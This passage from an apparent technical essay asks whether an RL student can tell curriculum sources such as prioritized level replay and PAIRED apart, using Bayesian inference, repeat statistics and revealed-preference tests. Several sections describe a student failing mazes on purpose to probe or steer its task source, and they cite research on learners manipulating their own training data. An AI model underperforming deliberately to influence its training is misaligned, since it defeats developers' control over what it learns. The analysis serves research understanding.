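| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Guesswork | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, never solved | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

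One of the older scores used in replay rules measures how far the student's results exceed its predictions. If the predictions are accurate, the score approximates regret on levels the student has solved at least once. If the predictions are poor, the rule mostly finds levels the student can already solve.

PAIRED rewards its adversary for the gap in performance between two particular students, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary has to learn to build levels that produce this gap, and in the maze runs that collapsed, it hardly did. In racing, its levels did produce the gap, but the protagonist still learned almost nothing.

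True regret is highest on solvable levels that no student has solved, but none of these methods gives those levels a high score, because they all estimate what is possible from what some student has already achieved. This keeps impossible levels from scoring highly. It also means that a source cannot detect the value of a new skill until a student has begun to learn it.

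## Can a learner tell the sources apart from the tasks it receives?

Prioritized level replay and PAIRED both give the student a long series of mazes. If the student plays each maze as well as it can and never tests how the source reacts, this series is its only evidence about the source. What it could learn from the series depends first on whether it can remember earlier mazes.

### Where the student could keep the evidence

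The maze students trained by Dennis and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues have a memory because they see only part of the maze at a time. They are recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from each step to the next. Training programs usually clear this state when an episode ends, so the student starts every maze with a blank memory and cannot compare that maze with the previous one.

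A single maze is weak evidence of which source supplied it. Long connected walls would suggest that the maze was not random, but replay and PAIRED both supply mazes like that.

Every maze a student trains on changes its weights a little, so the curriculum does affect the weights. Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared students trained with replay and with domain randomization, which picks levels at random, in Kinetix, a large set of simulated physics tasks. After 2 billion steps, with five training runs per method, the replay students had higher returns. They also had larger gradients (the signals that drive weight changes), internal representations that were more alike across situations, and value estimates that ranked outcomes less accurately. A researcher who measured these in an unfamiliar student might be able to guess which method had trained it. Obando-Ceron and colleagues caution that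 their comparison doesn't establish that replay caused the differences. The comparison also didn't include a learned adversary.

The student is worse placed than the researcher to tell the sources apart. Its reward depends on reaching goals, so nothing in training teaches it to report which source it has. The curriculum shows only in how the student plays. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that a student trained with robust replay solved mazes by roughly following the right-hand rule, keeping a wall on its right. This habit would be just as useful in similar mazes from PAIRED. The student's value estimate at the start of a maze also reflects how well it has been doing lately, but either source could lead to an estimate of 0.6.

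### A memory that lasts across episodes

Developers could instead let the memory carry over from one maze to the next. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains what a network with such a memory learns to do under the right training. Its simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias. The training program picks a bias at random, tosses the coin ten times, and has the network predict each toss from the earlier ones. Then it clears the memory and repeats the process with a new bias. The network never observes the bias, so it can predict well only by inferring the bias from the tosses. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ for heads. After three heads in four tosses, that is 4/6.

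The same reasoning applies to any set of possible sources. If $\theta$ labels the source and $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before step $t$, the best predictor is

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

Each possible source implies its own prediction of the next observation. The network's output is the average of these predictions, weighted by how probable each source is given the observations so far. This is Bayesian inference, though nobody programs it in. The network's weights stay fixed while it predicts, so all the updating happens in its memory.

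For the coin, the memory has to hold only two numbers, the counts of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on this task and plotted its internal states. The plot closely resembled the grid that the two counts would form.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Each task lasted 20 steps and had a known optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal algorithms. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the theory with two conditions, that the network can represent the best predictor and that training fully converges. It adds that experiments have confirmed the result for recurrent networks and for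 transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Applied to task sources instead of coins, the theory suggests how to train a student to recognise its source. Developers would train it on many complete curricula, some from replay and some from PAIRED, and clear its memory only between curricula. They would also reward it for predicting the next level, or for something else that depends on the source. Its memory should then track the probability of each source. Dennis's and Jiang's students had no such training. Each met a single source throughout, so it had nothing to compare that source with.

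Such training would take a lot of computing time. The coin network learned from 100,000 sequences, and here each sequence would be a whole training run. In the mazes, Jiang and colleagues needed about 100 hours for a replay run and 160 for a PAIRED run, so 50,000 of each would take 13 million hours. Newer simulators are far faster, and a student might need many fewer examples than the coin network had.

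Some of this learning might also happen without anyone planning it. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with limited memory, reading one endless stream of data, must repeatedly return to some memory state. Each return works like a reset, so the stretches in between act as separate training sequences, and the network can learn to infer the state of the data's generator. For instance, a student whose memory never clears might learn to anticipate a run of hard mazes. Ortega and colleagues note that developers cannot easily control what a network learns this way.

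Even a well-trained student could recognise only the kinds of source included in its training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) observes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainties involved. If the student had trained only on replay and PAIRED and then received levels from ACCEL, it would divide all its probability between replay and PAIRED. After enough levels, it would probably become nearly certain of the wrong source.

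### What the levels look like

Dennis and colleagues tracked the number of blocks in each maze and the length of the shortest path to the goal. With domain randomization, both stayed constant or varied at random. PAIRED's mazes began with few blocks and short paths, and both measures gradually rose.

Jiang and colleagues made the same measurements for replay. The mazes the rule selected were more complex than the random ones it selected from, and their paths grew longer throughout training. PAIRED's mazes took far longer to reach the same complexity. With REPAIRED, which combines a trained adversary with replay, complexity grew quickly at first, but PAIRED's mazes later became more complex.

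Each source also gives the student a different mixture of mazes. In these experiments, about half of a replay student's mazes were new random ones, so simple mazes kept appearing among the harder ones until training ended. PAIRED draws all its mazes from a single distribution, which shifts as the adversary's weights change. With robust replay, the random mazes don't directly change the student's weights, so the student could detect the mixture only if it had a memory that lasted across episodes.

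| Source | Blocks and path lengths | Exact repeats | How quickly the levels can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Constant on average | Practically none | They don't adapt |
| Replay | Replayed mazes are more complex than new ones, and their paths lengthen steadily | Frequent | From one level to the next |
| PAIRED | Simple at first, then a slow rise | Practically none, unless the adversary collapses | Over many weight updates |
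| REPAIRED | A quick rise at first, then a slower one | Frequent | From one level to the next for old mazes, over many updates for new ones |

The table describes mazes with up to 25 blocks. In other experiments, PAIRED's mazes became sparser or its racing tracks became simpler, so its levels do not always get more complex.

### Exact repeats

Repeats are the strongest evidence in the table, because there are so many possible mazes. The number of ways to place 25 blocks on 169 tiles is

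$$\binom{169}{25} \approx 5 \times 10^{29}$$

or roughly $10^{30}$. The positions of the start and the goal multiply this by about another 20,000.

A random generator does not produce all these layouts equally often. Some of its choices fall on occupied tiles, so a typical random maze ends up with about 23 blocks. This raises the chance that two random mazes have identical walls to about 1 in $2 \times 10^{28}$. Ten million mazes form about $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs, so the chance that any two of them share a wall layout is still below 1 in 100 trillion.

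Under replay, levels repeat quickly. With the settings Jiang and colleagues used for mazes, half the levels are replays, and the formula assigns about 61% of those to the top-ranked maze, or about 30% of all levels. While a maze stays top-ranked, the student has a better than 99% chance of getting it at least twice in 20 levels. In practice the wait would be longer, because Jiang and colleagues ran 32 copies of the environment in parallel, and a memory attached to one copy would record only about one level in 32.

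In this setting, an exact repeat is close to proof that the source keeps a buffer. It does not show that the source is untrained, because REPAIRED has both a buffer and a trained adversary. A near-repeat would suggest ACCEL. Two random mazes with 25 blocks each share fewer than four block positions on average, so a new maze that shares 23 with an earlier one is probably an edited copy.

The test is much weaker when the set of levels is small. In the Procgen experiments, students trained on 200 levels per game. Drawing uniformly from 200 levels gives an even chance of a repeat by the 17th draw, so a repeat is almost no evidence of a buffer. The student would have to look at how unevenly the levels recur, because replay strongly favours a few levels at any given time, while uniform sampling gives each level the same share in the long run.

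A trained adversary can also repeat mazes if it comes to choose from only a few tiles for each block. With two equally likely tiles for each of the 25 blocks, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, wall layouts, and the chance of a repeat reaches one half after about 7,000 mazes. If it instead picks the same tile 99% of the time for each block, 78% of its mazes have the same walls. A student could easily mistake these repeats for mazes replayed from a buffer.

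The student's limited view also makes repeated mazes harder to recognize. The maze students see a square of 7 by 7 tiles, with themselves at one edge. If the whole square lies inside the maze, two random mazes look the same at the start about once in 1.5 million pairs. A student that has played 2,000 mazes has about 2 million pairs to compare, so it should expect one or two false matches. False matches are much more common when the student starts facing the outer wall. The student can also miss a real repeat if it takes a different route the second time and does not remember the opening view.

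The repeat test also needs far more memory than the coin task. In the coin task, the network can discard the order of the tosses, because heads followed by tails leads to the same predictions as tails followed by heads. But any earlier maze might come back in the repeat test, so the student has to store something about each one. Ortega and colleagues note that when a network cannot merge different histories, the number of cases it must tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

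### Odds from path lengths

A student that remembers no individual mazes can still gather evidence about their source by counting how many have long paths. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of mazes from replay have long paths, compared with 30% from PAIRED. Each maze with a long path then multiplies the odds in favour of replay by 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, and each maze without one multiplies them by 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79.

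If replay is the source, 60 mazes will contain about 27 long paths and 33 short ones. Starting from even odds, the student ends up at

$$1.5^{27} \times 0.786^{33} \approx 20$$

or 20 to 1 in favour of replay. The memory needs to hold only two counts, as with the coin.

Sixty mazes are enough only on average. The number of long paths varies by chance, so about one time in eight the odds after 60 mazes would still favour PAIRED. The starting odds also matter, since a student that began by thinking PAIRED ten times as likely as replay would end up at only 2 to 1 for replay.

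The number of mazes needed rises steeply as the two sources become more alike. If the shares were 45% and 40%, the student would need about 580 mazes to reach the same odds. The calculation also requires each maze to be drawn independently, so it doesn't hold for replay. If the same long-path maze appears 20 times among 60 mazes, the student has far less evidence about the overall share of long paths than 60 independent draws would provide.

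### When both sources drift

Fixed percentages are the least realistic part of this example, because both sources change during training. Suppose the shares rise from 45% halfway through training to 60% at the end for replay, and from 30% to 45% for PAIRED. If PAIRED built all of the last 60 mazes, a student that still uses the halfway figures will typically conclude that replay built them, at odds of 20 to 1.

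Knowing how far training had progressed would not fully solve this, because the levels also depend on the student. A fast learner with PAIRED might get long paths as early as a slow learner with replay does. The sources may also become harder to distinguish later in training, since in theory both end up supplying high-regret levels, and PAIRED's mazes eventually become as complex as replay's.

The student would therefore have to work out what each source would have sent, given the student's own history. The Bayesian formula allows for this, since each source's prediction can depend on everything that came before. The calculation is feasible for replay, where the rule's scores come from the student's own returns and value predictions. A student with access to the scores could check whether the mazes that reappear are the ones with the highest scores. With the settings above, the top-ranked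 maze should account for about 61% of replays. A source that drew uniformly from a buffer of 4,000 would pick that maze once in 4,000 draws on average. This comparison works even if the mazes keep changing.

The student can't run such a check on PAIRED. The adversary's reward depends on the antagonist's returns and its choices depend on its weights, and the student observes neither. The student could identify replay by confirming a detailed prediction, but it would have to identify PAIRED mainly by ruling out the alternatives.

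### What no series of levels can settle

All these tests compare specific candidates, such as replay with a 4,000-maze buffer and PAIRED with a 25-block adversary. They work because the candidates assign different probabilities to the next level. The student cannot use these tests to determine whether its source has a goal.

From the student's side, a source is a rule $q(\ell \mid h)$ that gives the probability of each possible next level $\ell$ after a history $h$. Any such rule can take the form of a lookup table, with one row for each possible history. If someone copied a trained adversary's probabilities into a table, the table and the adversary would follow the same rule. After any series of levels, the likelihood ratio between them would be

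$$\prod_t \frac{q(\ell_t \mid h_t)}{q(\ell_t \mid h_t)} = 1$$

The student's odds would not change, however many levels it played. The argument also works in reverse, because developers can train a large enough network to copy a table as closely as they like.

Experiments by Mikulik and colleagues provide a small real example. They compared trained networks with mathematically derived optimal algorithms, using the computer science notion of simulation. One machine simulates another if each state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, so that the same inputs take both through corresponding states and produce the same outputs. The networks and the algorithms approximately simulated each other. Anyone who saw only their predictions would have found it very hard to tell which came from a network trained to reduce its errors and which came from a formula.

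More data would not solve this problem. Ortega and colleagues give the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and ask for the next number. Most people say 5, but 29 also fits, because the formula $t^4 - 10t^3 + 35t^2 - 49t + 24$ gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 29. A learner that sees the fifth number can tell which of the two rules is wrong. But if the sequence continues 5, 6, 7, the learner can't tell from any further number whether a trained network or a simple counter is producing it.

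Developers could fool a single student with something much smaller than the lookup table. A table covering every possible series of 20 mazes would need about $10^{600}$ rows, so nobody could build it, and a learner that favours simple explanations could reasonably ignore it. Instead, developers could save every maze that PAIRED builds for one student, then train an exact copy of that student on the recording, with the same starting weights and random numbers. The copy makes the same moves and gets the same mazes in the same order, but its source is now a fixed list that reacts to nothing and earns no reward. The copy could discover this only by doing something that the original student did not do.

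A student with experience of many curricula could still make a good guess about how its source works. If most slowly drifting series in its past came from trained adversaries, it could reasonably conclude that the next one does too. That inference relies on a correlation in its training data and would fail if the series were replayed from a recording. To conclude that a trained adversary has a goal, the student would also need an account of what having a goal requires, which it could not get from the mazes.

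## Can a learner tell them apart by changing its own behaviour?

A student that trains on a recording of PAIRED's mazes can discover that they are recorded by playing differently from the student the adversary built them for. If it deliberately fails mazes it could solve, the recorded mazes that follow will stay the same, whereas a live source may change them in response.

Deliberate failure also keeps the student from wrongly concluding that a source is responding to it. Suppose a source adds a wall every thousand episodes and ignores the student. The student improves with practice, so the mazes get harder as its play gets better, just as they might if the source were responding. To test for a response, the student can toss a coin before some of its mazes and fail on purpose whenever it lands heads. Because the coin has no connection with the schedule or the student's skill, any systematic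 difference between the mazes that follow heads and those that follow tails must have been caused by the failures. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl draw the same contrast between active intervention and passively collected data in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, for problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

### Failing on purpose

Suppose a student always solves mazes with long corridors, earning 0.9 on them and predicting 0.9. It then starts standing still in all of these mazes and earns nothing. Its value estimate comes from earlier experience, so at first it still predicts 0.9. This example assumes no discounting and $\lambda = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

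Under the original replay score, the first failure produces a surprise of 0.9. If no other maze scores higher, that maze now ranks first, and with the settings Jiang and colleagues used for mazes, its chance of being the next level rises from close to zero to about 30%. But if the student keeps failing, its value estimate falls towards zero, the surprise shrinks, and the maze is replayed less and less often, as Jiang and colleagues expected of levels that are too hard.

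The two later scores rise at different times. Positive value loss counts only returns that are higher than predicted, so it stays at zero while the student keeps failing. It jumps to 0.9 when the student solves a corridor maze again after learning to expect failure. Maximum Monte Carlo is the best return so far minus the current prediction. It is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 after the first failure, rises towards 0.9 as the prediction falls, and stays there for as long as the student keeps failing.

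With PAIRED, the failures raise the adversary's reward for a corridor maze from 0 to 0.9, provided that the antagonist still earns 0.9 there. The student notices nothing until the adversary has updated its weights many times. A toy model gives an idea of the delay. Let the adversary build a corridor maze with probability $q$ and an open room otherwise, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of a corridor maze. The simplest policy-gradient update changes $\theta$ on average by

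$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, q(1-q)\,(R_{\text{corridor}} - R_{\text{room}})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and each $R$ is the adversary's reward for that kind of maze. With $\eta = 0.1$ and no reward for open rooms, the share of corridor mazes climbs from 10% to 50% in about 150 updates. If the antagonist earned only 0.45 in corridor mazes, this would take about 300 updates. If the share started at 1%, it would take about 1,200, because the adversary would rarely try the mazes that now pay. And if the antagonist fails too, the reward stays at zero and nothing happens, however long the student stands still. The step size is invented and PPO uses a more complicated update, so only the pattern carries over.

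If the student fails corridor mazes and the tasks it receives do not change, the source might not use the student's results, or it might be a PAIRED adversary whose antagonist cannot solve corridor mazes either. It is hard for the student to tell which, because it cannot observe the antagonist.

### Which predictions differ

The student can also look at the mazes that are new to it. Replay takes new mazes from a random generator, so the proportion with long corridors stays the same whatever the student does. A PAIRED adversary changes that proportion, because each update affects every maze it might build.

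Another test changes the student's value predictions but not its play. All three replay scores use those predictions, while PAIRED's regret estimate uses only returns. Suppose a researcher lowers the student's predictions in corridor mazes from 0.9 to 0.4 for a few episodes, and the student still earns 0.9. All three replay scores rise from 0 to 0.5, and PAIRED's estimate does not change.

The table gives the expected responses, assuming in the last two rows that the antagonist solves the corridor mazes. "PAIRED with search" is the version that uses random edits instead of the trained adversary.

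| Source | After one failure | While failures continue | Unseen corridor mazes | After lowered predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording or fixed schedule | No response | No response | No response | No response |
| Replay, original score | That maze soon returns | Corridor mazes fade from replay | No response | Corridor mazes return |
| Replay, positive value loss | No response | No response | No response | Corridor mazes return |
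| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | No response | Corridor mazes return and stay | No response | Corridor mazes return |
| PAIRED with search | That maze soon returns | Corridor mazes keep returning | More common, as edited copies | No response |
| PAIRED | Nothing noticeable | Corridors slowly become more common | Slowly more common | No response |

PAIRED with search has no trained parameters, yet it matches PAIRED on most of the table. Both keep responding as long as the antagonist scores higher than the student, both produce new corridor mazes, and neither uses the student's predictions. They differ in speed and in whether the new mazes are edited copies of old ones.

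How fast a source responds is, in general, a poor guide to whether it was trained. A designer could slow the search version down by averaging each score over thousands of episodes, and the trained teacher of Li and colleagues can respond without a weight update. By intervening, a student can learn what a source's score depends on and how fast the source acts on it. But, as with watching, it cannot always tell a rule from a trained network, because the two can respond to every possible intervention in the same way.

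### Friends and foes

In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) ask the related question of how an agent can detect from raw data whether its environment is helping it, working against it or ignoring it. They define these three cases by how the environment can react to the agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions rather than the actions themselves.

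The first experiment uses four two-armed bandits. In each of 1,000 rounds, the bandit hides a reward behind one of two arms and the agent pulls one. The agent either tosses a fair coin every round to choose an arm, or pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. Both strategies pull the two arms about equally often, so they would earn the same if the rewards depended only on the arm.

The general model is a one-shot game. The agent starts from a prior strategy $Q(X)$ and moves to $P(X)$, while the environment moves from $Q(Z)$ to $P(Z)$. With $U$ as the agent's payoff, the objective is

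$$J = \mathbb{E}[U(X,Z)] - \frac{1}{\alpha}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big) - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)$$

The $D_{\text{KL}}$ terms (Kullback–Leibler divergences) measure how far each player has moved from its prior, and they act as a cost. The agent maximises $J$. The environment maximises it too if $\beta$ is positive and minimises it if $\beta$ is negative. The size of $\beta$ sets how far the environment can afford to move, and at zero it stays at its prior. For a given agent strategy, its best response is

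$$P(z) \propto Q(z)\,\exp\Big(\beta \sum_x P(x)\,U(x,z)\Big)$$

In the bandit experiment, the prior places the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. The formula then gives these chances of a reward per pull:

| Bandit | β | Arm 1, coin tosses | Arm 2, coin tosses | Arm 1, fixed | Arm 2, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
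| B, friendly | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| C, adversarial | −1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| D, very adversarial | −2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

An agent that only chooses arms at random cannot distinguish the four bandits. It has to become predictable before their differences show, and being predictable in a hostile environment loses it a lot of reward.

In a second experiment, the agent chose among four arms with average payoffs ranging from −0.2 to 0.2, where arms with higher averages had narrower spreads. With $\beta$ near zero, the best strategy was mostly to pull the arm with the highest average. The agent had to mix its choices against adversarial bandits, but did best by committing to a single arm with friendly ones. As $\beta$ increased, the best arm to commit to had a lower average and a wider spread, because the bandit can shift a widely spread payoff more easily.

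The last experiment paired a classifier with an environment that chose the labels of 25 points on a grid. A slightly adversarial environment ($\beta = -0.1$) changed labels near the classifier's boundary, and a more adversarial one ($\beta = -1$) flipped nearly all of them. When the agent could also react, it did much better by randomising its classifier slightly.

A learner can estimate $\beta$ from experience. Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015) showed this in *Reactive bandits with attitude* for bandits with a single attitude parameter, where the player learns by Bayesian filtering. Ortega and Legg caution that learning an attitude over repeated rounds requires further assumptions, such as an environment that does not change over time. Adaptive curricula break that assumption.

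### What an attitude leaves out

The definition measures both direction and strength by the student's payoff, so a source that maximises regret can look hostile. For example, suppose a source starts by choosing equally often among the three mazes in the earlier table of returns and regrets. A hostile source then applies the best-response formula to returns with $\beta = -1$, while a regret-seeking source applies it to regrets with $\beta = 1$.

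| Maze | Student's return | Regret | Hostile source | Regret-seeking source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reachable, student arrives in 35 steps | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% | 19% |
| Goal reachable, student never arrives | −1.0 | 1.8 | 44% | 70% |
| Goal walled off | −1.0 | 0 | 44% | 11% |

The student's average return would be −0.57 if the source ignored it. The return falls to −0.84 with the hostile source and −0.75 with the regret-seeking one. A student that looked only at its returns would class both as foes, although the regret-seeking source mostly sends mazes the student could learn from.

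The definition does not depend on whether the response was learned. All four bandits use the same formula with different values of $\beta$, and the "very adversarial" one follows a fixed rule, just as prioritized level replay does. A trained network that responded the same way would get the same $\beta$.

Ortega and Legg also suggest using the mutual information $I(\pi; z \mid x)$ to test whether an environment is reactive at all. It measures how much knowing the agent's strategy $\pi$ helps predict the environment's choice $z$ when the agent's action $x$ is already known. This is zero if the environment does not react, so a positive value means the environment must have some access to the private strategy.

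In a curriculum, the result depends on what counts as the action. If $x$ covers only the student's moves in the latest maze, both replay and PAIRED can give a positive value, because both are still affected by earlier mazes. If $x$ is the complete record of the student's moves and returns, the student's strategy adds no information about PAIRED's next maze. Replay also uses the student's value estimates, which are not in the record, so replay's value can still be positive. By this test, replay's rule has access to private information of the student's that PAIRED's trained adversary lacks.

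### Testing for a utility maximiser

Economists can test whether a buyer's choices could come from maximising some fixed utility function. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar and pears 2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for 5 dollars. Two apples and one pear would have cost only 4, so the shopper apparently prefers the first basket. The next day the prices are swapped, and the shopper pays 5 dollars for two apples and one pear, though the first basket would have cost 4. If more fruit is always better, no fixed utility function can explain both purchases.

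Afriat's theorem turns this into a complete test. For prices $\alpha_t$ and purchases $\beta_t$, some increasing utility function fits the data if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of observations,

$$u_s - u_t - \lambda_t\,\alpha_t \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_t) \le 0$$

A standard linear programming solver can check this. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) applies the test to an enemy radar that may be adapting its signal to its target. The target's manoeuvres serve as prices, the precision with which the radar measures each component of the motion serves as purchases, and a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio serves as the budget. In simulations with 50 random manoeuvres, radars with three different utility functions all passed, while a radar that responded at random failed with high probability.

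When the observer's measurements are noisy, a real maximiser can fail the test by accident. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore find the smallest relaxation of the inequalities that lets the data pass, and compare it with what noise alone would produce. This caps the rate of false alarms, but more random radars pass as the noise grows. Choosing the manoeuvres to suit the test substantially reduced the rate at which random radars passed. The approach assumes that the radar responds as well as it can, and they note that a radar aware of the probing might respond badly on purpose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies the theorem to radars in the same way.

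A task source has no obvious prices. When a student fails corridor mazes on purpose, it changes how much regret they offer, which alters the source's supposed utility rather than its budget. But a similar test is possible. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ list the student's regret on each kind of maze in two periods, and let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ list the share of each kind that the source sends. Suppose the source maximises average regret minus some fixed cost $c$ that depends on the shares. Each period's choice must then be at least as good as the other would have been:

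$$r_1\cdot\beta_1 - c(\beta_1) \ge r_1\cdot\beta_2 - c(\beta_2), \qquad r_2\cdot\beta_2 - c(\beta_2) \ge r_2\cdot\beta_1 - c(\beta_1)$$

Adding the two removes the unknown cost and leaves

$$(r_1 - r_2)\cdot(\beta_1 - \beta_2) \ge 0$$

Roughly, a kind of maze should not become rarer when its regret goes up.

The score-based part of prioritized level replay passes the test perfectly if the rule's own scores replace regret. The rule assigns a fixed list of probabilities by rank, giving the largest to the maze with the highest score. No other assignment of those probabilities would produce a higher average score, so the rule behaves exactly like a maximiser that can only reorder the list. Draws based on staleness would make the result less clear, as would scores that track regret badly.

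A PAIRED adversary can fail the same test. In the toy model, suppose the student fails corridor mazes for 148 updates, so that their share rises from 10% to 50%. It then solves them again and fails open rooms instead, for 74 updates. Corridor mazes average 23.2% of levels in the first period and 32.5% in the second, because the share starts the second period high and comes down slowly. With a regret of 0.9 on whichever kind the student is failing, the left side of the inequality is

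$$1.8 \times (0.232 - 0.325) \approx -0.17$$

The student would conclude that the fixed rule maximises something and the trained adversary does not. Longer periods would correct the mistake about the adversary. If the conclusion about the rule is also a mistake, longer periods would not correct it, because the test checks only whether the choices fit some utility function, and a formula's choices can fit one as well as an agent's can.

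### Testing a specific hypothesis

Bayesian inference compares candidate sources with each other. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that the resulting probabilities measure relative likelihood and cannot show that any candidate is correct.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test that can reject a hypothesis about another agent's behaviour without comparing it with a rival hypothesis. The hypothesis gives the probability of each action the agent could take at each step. The algorithm draws many imaginary action sequences from these probabilities and scores both the real and imaginary sequences by how well they match the hypothesis. It uses the imaginary sequences to estimate how much such scores vary by chance. The observer rejects the hypothesis if the real sequence's score would be very unusual under it.

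The first trials of the test used agents whose action probabilities were random, changed over time, and did not depend on what other agents did. Over 10,000 steps, the test made the right decision close to 100% of the time with most scoring methods. One exception was a score based only on how often each action occurred, because in the long run all these agents used every action about equally often.

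The test did worse on agents that adapted to the other player in 78 simple games. It usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it also accepted many wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the test not probing the agent. An agent's behaviour might be a decision tree with a branch for each of the observer's past actions, and an observer that never takes some of those actions never sees the branches where the hypothesis is wrong. When the observer acted at random, accuracy improved greatly for decision trees but stayed fairly low for neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities.

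A student that always plays its best sees only how the source of its tasks responds when the student is trying. Failing on purpose occasionally would show it more of the source's behaviour.

Replay suits this test well because a student that knows the rule's settings and scores can calculate the replay probabilities. Under the replay hypothesis, half of the levels should be repeats, so 20 levels in a row without one would have a probability of about one in a million. If the levels came from PAIRED instead, the student would soon reject the replay hypothesis.

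The test does not work directly on PAIRED, because the student cannot observe the adversary's weights or the antagonist's returns. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy assume that the other agent's behaviour depends only on what the observer knows, and leave such hidden information to future work. The evidence for both this method and the radar test comes from simulated games and radars, so it is uncertain how many levels either would need in a real curriculum.

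### Why an ordinary student would not run these tests

The student loses reward whenever it fails deliberately as a test. In the corridor example, it loses 0.9 per maze, and any benefit from knowing where the mazes come from arrives in later episodes. Ordinary training credits an action only with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, so it makes deliberate failures less likely, just as it does mistakes.

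The same reasoning applies to a student that could get easier mazes by failing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing their own future data. It calls an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if it actually does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For an ordinary student, any incentive to steer the task source is normally hidden.

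They found that it does not always stay hidden. One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The reward depends on the current action and the previous one:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current step, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5 and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the current step's reward counts and the agent should defect. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method did defect.

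Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed this. Agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward stayed the same, but the selection step favoured learners whose earlier actions led to better results later. Something similar happened in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess made future targets easier to predict.

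Selection across time was not the only cause. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, even though these used no population, and its agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that usually cooperates mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. To that agent, cooperation then looks about as good as defection, even though it ignores the future.

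Something similar could happen in a curriculum if developers selected students by the return each earned on its own training levels. Under the original replay score, mazes that a student always fails are replayed less and less. A student that gave up on hard mazes might therefore end up with easier ones and a higher average return, and the selection step would copy it. Judging every student on the same fixed set of mazes would remove this advantage.

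Krueger and colleagues propose a different remedy, rotating the learners through several copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits another learner. This returned the results of both tests to nearly normal, with some exceptions in small populations, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. It would also work badly in an adaptive curriculum, because each student would get levels chosen for another student.

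Even if training reveals an incentive to steer the source, that doesn't give the student a reason to identify it. A student could learn that failing brings easier mazes without representing what kind of process sends them. Training would favour behaviour that tests the source only if it rewarded the student's total return over many episodes, let the student's memory last from one maze to the next, and included sources different enough that the student should play differently depending on which one it faced.

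## Would knowing the kind of source change what the learner should do?

A task source affects a student only through the levels it sends. A student that knows how its source responds to it can choose a better policy. Whether a formula or a trained network produces the responses matters only when the student has to predict responses it has not seen.

### Three rules for choosing a policy

Suppose a student must commit to one of three policies before it sees any mazes. It can head straight for the goal, which works perfectly in open mazes and fails in corridor mazes. It can follow the wall, which is slow in both. Or it can head for the goal and follow a wall only when it gets stuck. The returns below are invented, and regret is how far a policy's return falls below that of the best of the three.

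| Policy | Return, corridor maze | Return, open maze | Average return | Worst return | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head straight | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Follow the wall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mixed | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

If the two kinds of maze are equally likely, heading straight has the highest average return. Following the wall has the highest worst-case return, and the mixed policy has the lowest maximum regret. Dennis and colleagues match these three criteria to domain randomization, the minimax adversary and PAIRED, respectively.

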